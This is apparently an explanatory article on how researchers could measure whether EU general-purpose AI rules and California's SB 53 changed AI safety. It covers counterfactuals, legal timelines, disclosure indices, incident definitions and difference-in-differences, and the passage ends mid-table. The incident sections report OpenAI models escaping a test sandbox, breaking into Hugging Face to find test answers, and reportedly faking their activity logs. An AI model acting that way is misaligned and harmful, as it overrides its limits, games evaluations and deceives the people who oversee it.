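# How to tell whether a law changed AI safety: research designs for the EU general-purpose AI rules and California's SB 53

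## What would it mean to say that a law changed AI safety?

Since August 2025, the European Union has placed legal safety duties on companies that build general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants. California followed in January 2026 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. Both laws concern severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. They work largely by requiring developers to document how they manage such risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start to apply in 2027. Whether these laws make AI development safer is a question about cause and effect, and we can't answer it from compliance records alone, because a company can comply by doing what it would have done anyway.

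A hypothetical developer released a model in 2024 with a 20-page system card, the report published with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards. Its 2026 model has a 200-page card and a much longer safety framework, the developer's published policy for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires both kinds of document, so it is an obvious possible explanation. But the 2026 model is also far more capable, so there is more to test and report. The company may have promised fuller reports before any legislature voted. Its rivals may have started publishing long cards, or its business customers may have asked for one. The EU rules could also be responsible. Any of these could produce longer documents, so the length alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

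### The world without the law

To choose between them, a researcher needs the counterfactual: what the developer would have published in 2026 had the law not existed. Statisticians have a compact notation for this. Let Y stand for a safety indicator, meaning a measured quantity that researchers take as a sign of how safely a company develops AI or how safely its models behave. Y(1) is the value of the indicator with the law, and Y(0) is its value without the law, for the same developer at the same moment. The effect of the law is then

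Y(1) − Y(0)

For a developer under the law, we can observe Y(1) but not Y(0), because the developer did not go through 2026 without the law. More data about the same developer in the same year does not help. A study can only find a substitute for Y(0), such as the developer's own past, a developer the law doesn't cover, or a place without such a law, and then argue that the substitute is a good one.

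Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose a checklist has twenty items of safety information, and the developer disclosed 8 of them in 2024 and 14 in 2026. If the 2024 figure owes nothing to the law, the observed rise of 6 splits into two parts:

observed change = [Y(1) in 2026 − Y(0) in 2026] + [Y(0) in 2026 − Y(0) in 2024]

The left-hand bracket is the effect of the law, and the right-hand bracket is the change that would have happened anyway. If the developer would have reached 12 items without the law, the law added 2. If competition would have cut its disclosures to 6 items, the law added 8, more than the whole observed rise. A law may also have had a large effect on an indicator that stays flat for two years, if the indicator would otherwise have fallen.

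A study also ought to name the "world without the law" it uses for comparison. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required annual audits by independent assessors and incident reports within 72 hours, among other things that the 2025 bill dropped. So "without SB 53" could mean that Newsom vetoed the second bill as well and California had no such law in 2026. It could also mean that the legislature passed something closer to SB 1047, in which case SB 53 might look like a loosening by comparison. Most people who ask about the law's effect probably have the veto in mind.

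A confounder is something other than the law that affects the indicator and coincides with the law's arrival or coverage. For example, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained its enforcement powers over model developers on 2 August 2026, days after an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that OpenAI confirmed the break-in and that the European Parliament member Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. If developers sealed off their test environments more carefully that autumn, the threat of fines or embarrassment over the break-in could explain the change, and comparing June with October would not separate the two.

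A confounder is an outside influence that arrives with the law or falls mainly on the companies the law covers, so its effect does not average out across developers. Other outside influences only add scatter to the data, which does average out with enough developers. For example, one company might happen to hire an editor who writes longer system cards.

### Which legal event, and on whom

"The AI Act improved safety" could mean several different things. The estimand is the exact effect that a study is designed to measure, defined by which legal event had the effect, whom it affected, and what the comparison is. Two careful studies of the same law can produce different numbers and both be right because they have different estimands.

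A law can change behaviour when it passes, when its duties take effect, and when enforcement begins. Once the text is final, a developer knows what it will have to produce and by when, so it may hire staff and rewrite its safety framework months before the duties apply. Economists call this anticipation. But a company that expects a delay has little reason to prepare early, and ActuIA's *New Milestone for the AI Act* reports that about fifty companies asked the EU to "stop the clock" on the Act. The start date adds the legal duty itself. Enforcement adds the prospect of a fine and, if the regulator acts, an actual fine.

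Different companies may respond at different points in this sequence. A company that worries about its legal standing, or about what its lawyers will sign, may act as soon as a duty exists, while one that mainly weighs costs may wait until it can be fined. The effects of passage, the duty and enforcement are therefore three estimands, and a study that measures only one should not present it as the effect of the law. If a law leads a developer to add 3 checklist items in the months after it is enacted and 1 more when the duty begins, a study that uses the day before the duty begins as its baseline will find an effect of 1 instead of 4.

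The next choice is whose behaviour to count. Most people have in mind the effect on covered developers, the companies that a given law binds because of their models' training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train them), their revenue or both. A law can also change the behaviour of companies it does not bind. A start-up below the threshold may adopt a safety framework like those of the large firms because its customers have come to expect one, or because it hopes to be large enough next year for the law to apply. This spillover makes Y(0) ambiguous, because "without the law" may mean that this one developer is exempt while the law still binds its rivals, or that the law does not exist for anybody.

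A second number in the brackets keeps the two apart. Let the first number show whether the law binds the developer, and the second whether the law exists at all. Then

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]

Suppose the average developer would disclose 14 items if the law bound it, 13 if it were exempt but the law bound its rivals, and 10 if there were no law. The law's total effect on a covered developer is 4 items, of which 1 comes from being bound and 3 come from the law's existence. A researcher who compares covered with exempt developers will find a difference of only 1 item and may report that the law did little, even though it increased disclosure across the industry. The 4-item effect is more useful to a legislator deciding whether to pass a law, while the 1-item effect is more useful to one considering whether to lower an existing law's threshold.

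The laws also overlap, since a large developer that sells its models in both Europe and California has duties under both. A study of SB 53 can then hope to measure only the effect SB 53 adds to that of the EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. That may be much smaller than the effect SB 53 would have had alone. In the extreme case, either law would be enough to make a developer run a certain test, so the developer would keep running it if only one law were removed. A researcher who examined one law at a time, holding the other fixed, would conclude that neither had any effect, even though the developer would stop running the test if both were removed.

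A usable estimand for the developer with the two-hundred-page system card might therefore be the effect of SB 53, from its signing onwards, on the number of checklist items that covered developers disclose when they release a model in 2026. The comparison is with a 2026 in which Newsom had vetoed the bill and the EU obligations had applied as they did. Each part of this definition rules out a different misreading.

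### The laws and their dates

The treatment here is a set of legal texts that took effect in stages, and one of those texts has changed along the way. This makes the treatment and its start date harder to define than in a medical trial, where the treatment is a pill taken at a known time.

| Date | Event | What changed for developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | No duties on general-purpose models yet |
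| July 2025 | Commission publishes the Code of Practice | Developers can see in detail what compliance may look like |
| 2 August 2025 | EU obligations begin to apply | Duties on newly released models, without fines |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Text final, no duties yet |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Duties and penalties together |
| 27 July 2026 | Amendment to the AI Act enters into force | Duties on models stay as they were |
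| 2 August 2026 | EU enforcement begins | Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and parts of Illinois's SB 315 take effect | Faster incident reporting |
| 2 August 2027 | EU grace period ends | Duties reach models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 1 January 2028 | Rest of SB 315 takes effect | Illinois framework duty and yearly outside audits |

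*Article 113* of the AI Act sets most of the European dates. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but Chapter V, which contains the duties on general-purpose models, applied from 2 August 2025. The fines for breaking those duties, in Article 101, did not apply until the general date. Neither did the Commission's powers to request documents, evaluate models and demand corrective measures, which Gao traces to Articles 91 to 93. For twelve months, then, developers had duties under the Act that the Commission could not enforce.

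In California, the developers' duties and the penalties for breaching them took effect together. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) sets no separate start date for the duties, so the state's usual rule applied and they took effect on 1 January 2026, 94 days after Newsom's signature. However good their data, researchers therefore cannot use the Californian dates to separate the effect of a duty from the effect of a possible fine, as they could in principle with the European dates.

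The European start date depends on when a model was placed on the market. Article 111, reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. A company that released one model in May 2025 and another in October 2025 had a different deadline for each. Whether the EU obligations apply on a given date can therefore depend on the model as well as the company.

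The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a legal category for uses such as safety components in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, although many people summarise it as a delay to the AI Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide named after the amendment's nickname, lists these duties among the rules that continue to apply. *Article 55*, the provision on the most capable models, still has its original wording.

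That guide is less reliable on the new enforcement powers in Articles 75a to 75d, which it describes as powers over model providers in general. The regulation ties them to certain AI systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A typical example would be a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model. The Commission's AI Office can now inspect such a company's premises and impose daily penalty payments until it complies. These powers are separate from the older ones over the models themselves, but they apply to many of the same companies.

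Three legal changes came within a single week in Europe. The amendment took effect, the Commission gained its powers over model providers, and a separate set of transparency rules began to apply. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that under those rules chatbots must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and AI-generated images, videos and audio must carry labels. A jump in some indicator in August 2026 could at best show the combined effect of all three changes, and even that would have to be separated from any effect of the Hugging Face break-in.

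The same report mentions more than 180 signatories to a voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content. That figure could be mistaken for the number of signatories to the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which providers may sign as a way of showing that they meet the EU obligations. The Code of Practice had a little over 25 company signatories, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act*.

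### Duties, thresholds and penalties

The EU obligations come in two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, though the AI Office can exempt a model above this threshold or include one below it. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) sets out the core of these heavier duties. Providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

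SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's, at 10^26 operations, and counts any later fine-tuning towards the total. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which cross that threshold and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company whose model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train therefore has the heavier European duties and none under SB 53. A company that crosses the Californian threshold but has less than $500 million in revenue must publish a basic report at release and report incidents, although the law's section on fines does not mention such companies.

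| | EU obligations (details mostly from the Code of Practice) | SB 53 | RAISE Act and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | All general-purpose models; heavier duties above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | Same lines as SB 53 |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office; public summary only where risk management needs it | Public, reviewed yearly, binding on the developer | Public; New York wants more detail, Illinois adds a yearly outside audit |
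| Report at release | Goes to the AI Office before release in the EU; public summary as above | Public, at or before release | As SB 53 |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Code rules out retaliation; an EU directive protects staff on EU-law contracts | No retaliation against risk staff; anonymous internal channel at large developers | Illinois follows SB 53 and adds state reporting routes |
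| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | Similar to SB 53 |

The European column combines the Act's general duties with the Code of Practice, which turns those duties into a written framework, a model report and deadlines in days. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a developer that declines to sign the Code must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. If such a developer had no framework, that alone would not prove a breach of the Act.

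The table is also relevant to the two-hundred-page system card. Under the Code of Practice, a developer sends the detailed report to the AI Office and publishes a summary only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate the risk. SB 53 requires the developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results on its own website, and allows it to do so in a system card. A longer public document therefore fits the Californian duty more directly than the European one, but this is only a clue, because those summaries would hardly fill two hundred pages. If a law explains the remaining pages, it does so through something other than simple compliance. For example, a developer that has to write a long report for the AI Office might publish most of it because the work is already done.

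Neither law sets a numerical standard for how safe a model must be. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures it requires. Developers have to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, which the act defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A large developer must then follow its own framework, and Kodama and Chen stress that the commitments in it become legally binding, with fines for breaking them. Some developers had published such frameworks before either law applied. They may take their old promises more seriously once the Attorney General can sue over them, or they may promise less in the next version. A study that assumes the effect must be positive could miss the second reaction.

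For a company with $10 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million under the European rules and $1 million per violation in California. If fear of fines drives behaviour, the European date of 2 August 2026 ought to matter more than the Californian date of 1 January 2026. But the maximum is a weak guide to the fine a developer actually expects, because a company would presumably discount it by the chance of having to pay. Stan put the EU's evaluation unit at 36 staff when enforcement began, and SB 53 leaves enforcement to California's Attorney General alone.

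New York and Illinois will add to the treatment before anyone has finished studying the first two laws. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their laws with California's as a single approach built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The new laws bind the same companies as California's, so they will not create new groups of covered developers. They mostly add faster reporting and more checking. Both give developers 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days, to report a critical safety incident (an event that a state law defines as serious enough that the developer must tell the authorities). From 2028, Illinois will also require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it wrote, published and followed its framework. The auditor will not judge whether the developer's models are safe. From January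 2027, a large developer will need a disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in Illinois, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

Anyone who codes these laws into a dataset should use the latest amended texts. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum explainer lists penalties under the RAISE Act of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. Those figures were correct for the bill then on the governor's desk, but New York lowered them in an amendment passed after the governor signed the bill and before the law takes effect.

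### How long the laws have had to work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged it "too early to assess in detail" how requirements like those in the EU AI Act, SB 53 and a new South Korean law would affect risk management practices or risk outcomes (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). More than 100 experts guided the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

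That was a reasonable position in February 2026, when the report came out. SB 53 had been in effect for about a month. The EU obligations had applied for six months, and the Commission could not issue fines for another six. More time has passed since then, but Bengio and colleagues also found that policymakers had limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their models, and about how well different safeguards work. Their wording also distinguishes practices from outcomes. A law could make every developer publish a better framework without changing the chance of a catastrophe, so a researcher has to decide whether to measure practices or outcomes.

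## Which safety indicators could show an effect, and do the laws change how they are measured?

Practices and outcomes are two steps in a longer causal chain. A legal duty leads a developer to write a document, such as a safety framework. The document may change what its staff do, such as which tests they run before a release. New practices may change how the model behaves, and a better-behaved model may cause fewer incidents. A researcher can look for the law's effect at any of these steps. The effect is easiest to find in the early steps, such as the documents, but a change there means least for safety.

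Suppose, for example, that a law leads eight of ten developers to add a test for help with biological weapons to their frameworks. Four of the eight start running the test, while the others were already running it or never do. Two of the four find a problem and fix their model. If each developer had a 1% annual chance of a catastrophic incident and the fix halves it, the expected number of incidents across all ten falls from 0.10 to 0.09 a year. Anyone who reads the frameworks will see the change immediately, but the eight additions overstate the gain in safety because only two of them led to a change in a model. Someone who counts incidents would have to wait about a century for the law to prevent one, and couldn't distinguish that from luck.

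Few of the existing indicators have a usable record from before August 2025, when the EU obligations began.

| Indicator | What it measures | How often | Since | Data from before the laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of safety frameworks | Commitments on paper | Occasionally | 2024 | Yes, but the first edition covered more kinds of document |
| Transparency index | What companies disclose | Every year or so | 2023 | Yes, but most questions changed in 2025 |
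| Checklist taken from the AI Act | Documentation of models | Once so far | June 2026 | Only by scoring older models in hindsight |
| Scorecard on changes after release | Disclosure about models already in use | Once so far | August 2026 | No |
| Mentions of the AI Act | Whether developers refer to the Act | Once so far | September 2026 | Not collected, though edit histories exist |
| Safety practice | Tests run, outside access, security | No regular series | – | Scattered disclosures |
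| Test results in system cards | Model behaviour | At major releases | Varies by developer | Yes, but the tests change |
| Public records of incidents | Harm that somebody noticed and wrote up | Continuously | Before the laws | Yes, but it depends on who is looking |
| SB 53 incident reports | Events that meet the legal definition | As they happen | January 2026 | No |

### Safety frameworks

The most detailed scores for frameworks come from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks of twelve companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. It scores each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for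 Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its rivals' best passage on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard can't fully explain the low scores.

These scores measure what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with strong internal practices but thin documents will therefore score too low, and one that breaks its commitments will score too high. Their example of a broken commitment is xAI, which had promised to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally contains them. The choice of documents also affects the ranking. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas the website AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The AI Safety Index, a broader set of company grades from the Future of Life Institute, also ranks Google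 DeepMind above Meta.

SaferAI's scores can't yet be compared over time. Its 2024 edition drew on everything the companies had published, including system cards and research papers, while the newer one covers only their frameworks. A company's score could therefore drop between the two even if its documents stayed the same.

SB 53 may also have changed which document researchers should score. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework". Stelling and colleagues instead scored Anthropic's voluntary policy from May 2025 because it was more comprehensive. That made sense for their purpose, but if other developers also keep a compliance document alongside a voluntary one, scoring the voluntary one could miss most of the law's effect.

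Another problem is that a framework's score depends on its wording. Stelling and colleagues gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Since SB 53 makes these commitments binding, a large developer's lawyers now have a reason to prefer "may". The law could therefore lower a developer's score by changing how the company words its promises, even if it runs the same tests as before.

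### The transparency index

The longest series on disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 items, from the sources of their training data to their whistleblower policy, and gives a point for each item they disclose in enough detail. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. A reader who compared these averages with the legal dates might conclude that transparency improved until the EU obligations took effect and then fell sharply.

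Both swings coincide with changes in how the researchers measured. In 2023 they relied on what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies used these to publish new information on 16.6 items on average, which is most of the 21-point rise. Of the 100 questions used in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones, and only 9 were unchanged. A company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The number of companies submitting reports also fell from 14 to 7. The team compiled reports for another 6, and these companies scored about half as much on average as those that submitted their own, partly because outsiders can't find what a company has never published.

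Some of the decline was real, but the averages don't show how much. AI21 Labs had published the size of its training data in 2024 and OpenAI had named the company that supplied its computing power, but neither did so in 2025. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower in 2025. The other two, IBM and Writer, scored higher despite the harder questions, with IBM rising from 64 to 95. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states simply that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

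The scoring process also affects the result. Wan and colleagues sent each company its draft scores, and the corrections and new disclosures that followed added 9.7 points on average. If a later edition handled this step differently, the change could easily hide a five-point effect of a law.

Wan and colleagues think the EU's Code of Practice had not yet affected how much companies disclosed. They chose the models in May 2025, before the Code was final, and fines were still a year away when they scored the companies. Companies that had signed the Code, including xAI, which signed only part of it, scored 11.2 points higher than those that hadn't. Without IBM, the gap shrinks to about 4 points. If the Code had not yet raised any scores, the gap probably reflects which companies chose to sign.

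The 2025 edition may be more useful as a baseline. Wan and colleagues aligned its questions on training data with the EU's template for developers' public summaries, and they expect the legal duty to raise scores from 2026. Scores have plenty of room to rise, since companies averaged 31% on how they acquired their data and 15% on what it contained. If the team keeps these questions, a rise only in the training data scores would be better evidence that the law had an effect than a rise in all scores, because the Act requires a public summary of training data but not public figures on, for example, computing power.

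### Scorecards written after the laws

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scores the documentation of 39 models against 21 criteria taken directly from the AI Act. The models scored between 18 and 38 out of 42, with a mean of 26.9. Apertus 70B, which Swiss AI designed with the Act in mind, scored highest. This is a plausible sign that the law had an effect, though a project that sets out to comply is not typical.

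A big advantage of checklists like this is that researchers can apply them to old documents. Google's Gemma 2 models, from 2024, scored 31, the same as the GPT-OSS models that OpenAI released days after the EU obligations began. Two companies' models can't show whether the law had an effect, but researchers could build the missing "before" period by scoring each developer's models from 2023 onwards. This only works if the developers haven't since rewritten the old documents, so archived copies would be safer than the current pages.

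*Silent Updates* (2026) scores nine companies on what they disclose about their models after release. The companies averaged 44.4% of the maximum, from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The scorecard came out in August 2026, when both laws already applied. It is harder to apply to earlier years, because an update that a company never announced in 2024 may have left nothing to score.

### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

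Most of the millions of models, datasets and demonstration apps on Hugging Face have a "card" that describes them. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) looked for references to the AI Act in more than 4.2 million cards, a million discussion threads and the notes attached to 73 million edits. They included material created up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible, to give developers some time to react. Two people then checked every match and removed false ones, such as texts in the Arosi language, whose code "aia" is also an abbreviation for the Act.

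That left 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 edits, or 1,567 records in all. About one card in 3,000 mentioned the Act. Roughly four in five of these cards contained a short statement about compliance or about who was responsible for it, and some owners passed that responsibility to their users. The discussions included 15 complaints about alleged violations, but one person had started ten of them.

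The study measures mentions of the Act, which can be very different from compliance. The search would miss a developer that published a full summary of its training data on the EU's template without naming the Act, and it would count one that claimed its model complied but had no evidence. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues make the same point. Some repository owners also misunderstood the law. One claimed an exemption because training had taken fewer than 10^23 operations, a figure that comes from non-binding guidelines and not from the Act. Many of the repositories are datasets or small projects that the EU obligations may not cover, so the low share of mentions is little evidence about the large developers.

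A few records are more informative than the count. In one discussion, the owners of the image generator Stable Diffusion said they had retired two old versions partly to get ahead of the Act's requirements, though they also wanted to tidy up their range of models.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues took a single snapshot, so they can't say whether mentions increased when the duties or the fines took effect. Hugging Face keeps the edit history of its repositories, so researchers could date the first mention on each card and see whether the dates cluster around August 2025 or August 2026. This would still measure only attention to the law, but it would allow a comparison with the period before the duties took effect.

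### Practice and model behaviour

Developers' practices are much harder to observe than their documents, because most public evidence of practice is itself a disclosure. In the 2025 transparency index, for instance, only 4 of 13 companies had tested their model for risks before release and published the results when they released it. The other nine may have run no tests, or may have run them without publishing the results at release. If a law raised that number from four to eight, we couldn't tell whether the four additional companies had started testing or had only started publishing. Illinois's audits should show practices more directly, but they too will begin with the law, so there will be no earlier figures to compare them with.

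Model behaviour is closer to what the laws are for, and developers report a good deal about it in system cards. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI report on whether a monitor can spot misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. All three publish results, but Anthropic defines and measures the main concepts differently, which makes it difficult to compare developers. The paper's own scores are also hard to compare, because it rates companies from 1 to 5 but defines only the two ends of the scale.

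Comparing one developer's successive models avoids the differences between companies, though test results also shift as the models change. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was notably harder to monitor. That report would correctly count as good news in a study of disclosure and bad news in a study of model behaviour. A law that requires honest reporting can therefore make published results look worse, particularly if developers previously left out unflattering ones.

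### What counts as an incident

The laws are ultimately meant to prevent incidents, and according to Stanford HAI, documented AI incidents are increasing. That may mean more harm, more use of AI or more people keeping records. SB 53 defines what developers must report, but mandatory reporting began with the law in January 2026, so there are no earlier reports to compare with. If developers filed five reports in 2026, for example, that would not show an increase from 2025, when nobody was collecting them.

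The definition also determines what gets counted, as a breach at Hugging Face showed. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models, including an unreleased prototype, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to a test of their hacking skills.

OpenAI called the incident an "unprecedented cyber incident". But an official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports under SB 53, said at a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

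Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had gone through the definition in July and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. A critical safety incident must fall into one of four categories. Three of them require actual harm, which at the least means that somebody was injured, and nobody was. The fourth needs no injury but sets three conditions, all of which an event must meet:

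- The model used deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible, but the public did not yet know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour. They considered this arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company.
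- The incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". They found this the hardest condition to satisfy, since the breach caused limited financial damage and was a long way from mass injury.

On the second condition, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* instead reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself.

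The first condition looks different given later evidence. Mission Local reports that an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found in late August that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs. That sounds a lot like deception, though the third condition would remain a serious obstacle. Whether an event counts can also depend on how thoroughly someone investigates it, and the investigators had agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

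A count of zero reports for July 2026 would therefore be compatible with one of the most serious AI incidents that any company had disclosed. The number of reports is roughly

reports = serious incidents × share that meets the definition × share of those that developers detect and report

If no incidents meet the definition, the count is zero, however many happened. Suppose ten serious incidents happen in a year and none meets the definition. The legislature then drops the requirement of injury, and eight of the next year's ten serious incidents qualify. If developers report half of those, the count rises from zero to four, although the number of serious incidents hasn't changed. OpenAI's leaders have since called for a stronger SB 53, so a change like this is possible. For now, reports under the New York and Illinois laws won't cover the incidents that fall outside California's definition,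 because those laws use the same definition word for word.

A researcher can partly avoid this problem by choosing a fixed definition, such as any case in which a model enters an outside system without permission, and applying it to every known event, whether or not the law required a report. The list could also include events from before 2026.

It would still depend on companies' willingness to talk. Hugging Face had announced the breach five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible, so this incident might have come to light anyway, but one without an outside victim might not. KQED noted at the time that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had no such incidents, and Anthropic and Meta were among the companies that later disclosed some. SB 53 could make companies more open, because reporting becomes routine, or less open, because a lawyer can now point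 out that an event falls below the threshold. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet, which gives the others a reason to stay silent. A rising count may therefore mean that AI has become more dangerous or that companies have become more open, and a researcher needs separate evidence of openness to tell which. One option is to track how often the victim or a journalist, rather than the developer, first makes an incident public.

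## Can jurisdictions be compared when the same model is sold everywhere?

Figures from before and after a law don't show what would have happened without it, so researchers can compare them with figures from a place that has no such law. If safety scores rise in Europe and stay flat elsewhere, worldwide changes such as better models can't easily explain the rise. Economists often make such comparisons, for example when one state raises its minimum wage and its neighbour doesn't. The comparison is harder for AI laws because a developer can sell the same model in both places, whereas a restaurant employs its staff in one state or the other.

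### Subtracting one change from another

The standard method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change over the same period in the group under the law. Suppose researchers score AI safety from 0 to 100 in two places. Without any law, scores would rise by 5 points in both. Place A passes a law that adds another 10 points to its score and has no effect in place B.

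| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place A, with the law | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| Place B, without it | 38 | 43 | 5 |
| A minus B | 2 | 12 | **10** |

As a formula, the estimate is

(A after − A before) − (B after − B before) = (55 − 40) − (43 − 38) = 10

Difference-in-differences avoids two errors. A researcher who looked only at A would credit the law with 15 points, including the 5 that would have come anyway. One who compared the two places only after the law would credit it with 12, including the 2-point lead A already had.

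Subtracting the change in a place without the law (B) from the change in a place with it (A) gives the law's effect only if both would have changed by the same amount without the law, an assumption known as parallel trends. They don't have to start at the same level. But if A's score rose by 15 points, 5 of which would have come without the law, and B's rose by 8, the estimate would be 15 − 8 = 7 points when the true effect was 10. Researchers usually check whether the two places moved together for several periods before the law. This makes the assumption more believable, but something else could still have pushed them apart in the same month as the law. Even this check is difficult for AI safety because there is little suitable data. The transparency index, for example, had only two editions before August 2025, and it scores companies, not places.

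The method also assumes that the law leaves the comparison group untouched.

### When the law's effect crosses the border

Now suppose 70% of the law's effect reaches B. This could happen if seven of ten developers change their product everywhere and the other three change it only in A. B then gains 5 points on its own and 7 from A's law.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place A, with the law | 40 | 55 | 15 |
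| Place B, without it | 38 | 50 | 12 |
| A minus B | 2 | 5 | **3** |

The law still adds 10 points in A, but the estimate is now 3 because the law also adds 7 points in B. The method subtracts those 7 points as if they would have happened without the law.

Let τ be the law's effect in A, s the share of it that spills over to B, and g the change that both places would have seen without the law. Then

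estimate = (g + τ) − (g + sτ) = (1 − s)τ

The estimate shrinks as more of a law's effect spreads to other jurisdictions, and when a developer makes one global change, s is 1 and the estimate is zero, however large τ is. A law that led every developer to double its safety testing worldwide would look the same as a law that did nothing.

Global deployment confounds the comparison because the law's effect also reaches the comparison group, which is supposed to show what would have happened without the law. Adding more countries to that group doesn't help if they all get the same model. This problem is different from the one posed by the break-in at Hugging Face, which was a rival explanation for any improvement in the autumn of 2026.

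A researcher who knew s could correct the estimate by dividing it by 1 − s. In the example, 3 ÷ 0.3 gives the true effect of 10. But s is usually a guess, and the corrected effect depends heavily on it. A guess of 60% gives 7.5, and a guess of 80% gives 15. The division also magnifies random error, so a margin of error of plus or minus 2 points becomes almost 7 in the example.

Spillover can also make the estimate too large. If a developer moved safety staff from its product in B to its product in A, B's score might rise by only 3 points instead of 5. The estimate would then be 12, including 2 points that reflect B's loss.

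Comparing the EU with the United States is also difficult because California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026. The comparison would therefore estimate the effect of the EU obligations minus any effect of SB 53. Laws in New York and Illinois will soon complicate it further.

### Which indicators can differ between places?

The size of s depends on the indicator. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer normally trains one and sells it everywhere. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, are then the same in Paris and Tokyo, so the result of a test for dangerous abilities applies in both cities. Developers can more easily vary other things between jurisdictions.

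| Indicator | Can it differ by place? | Main difficulty |
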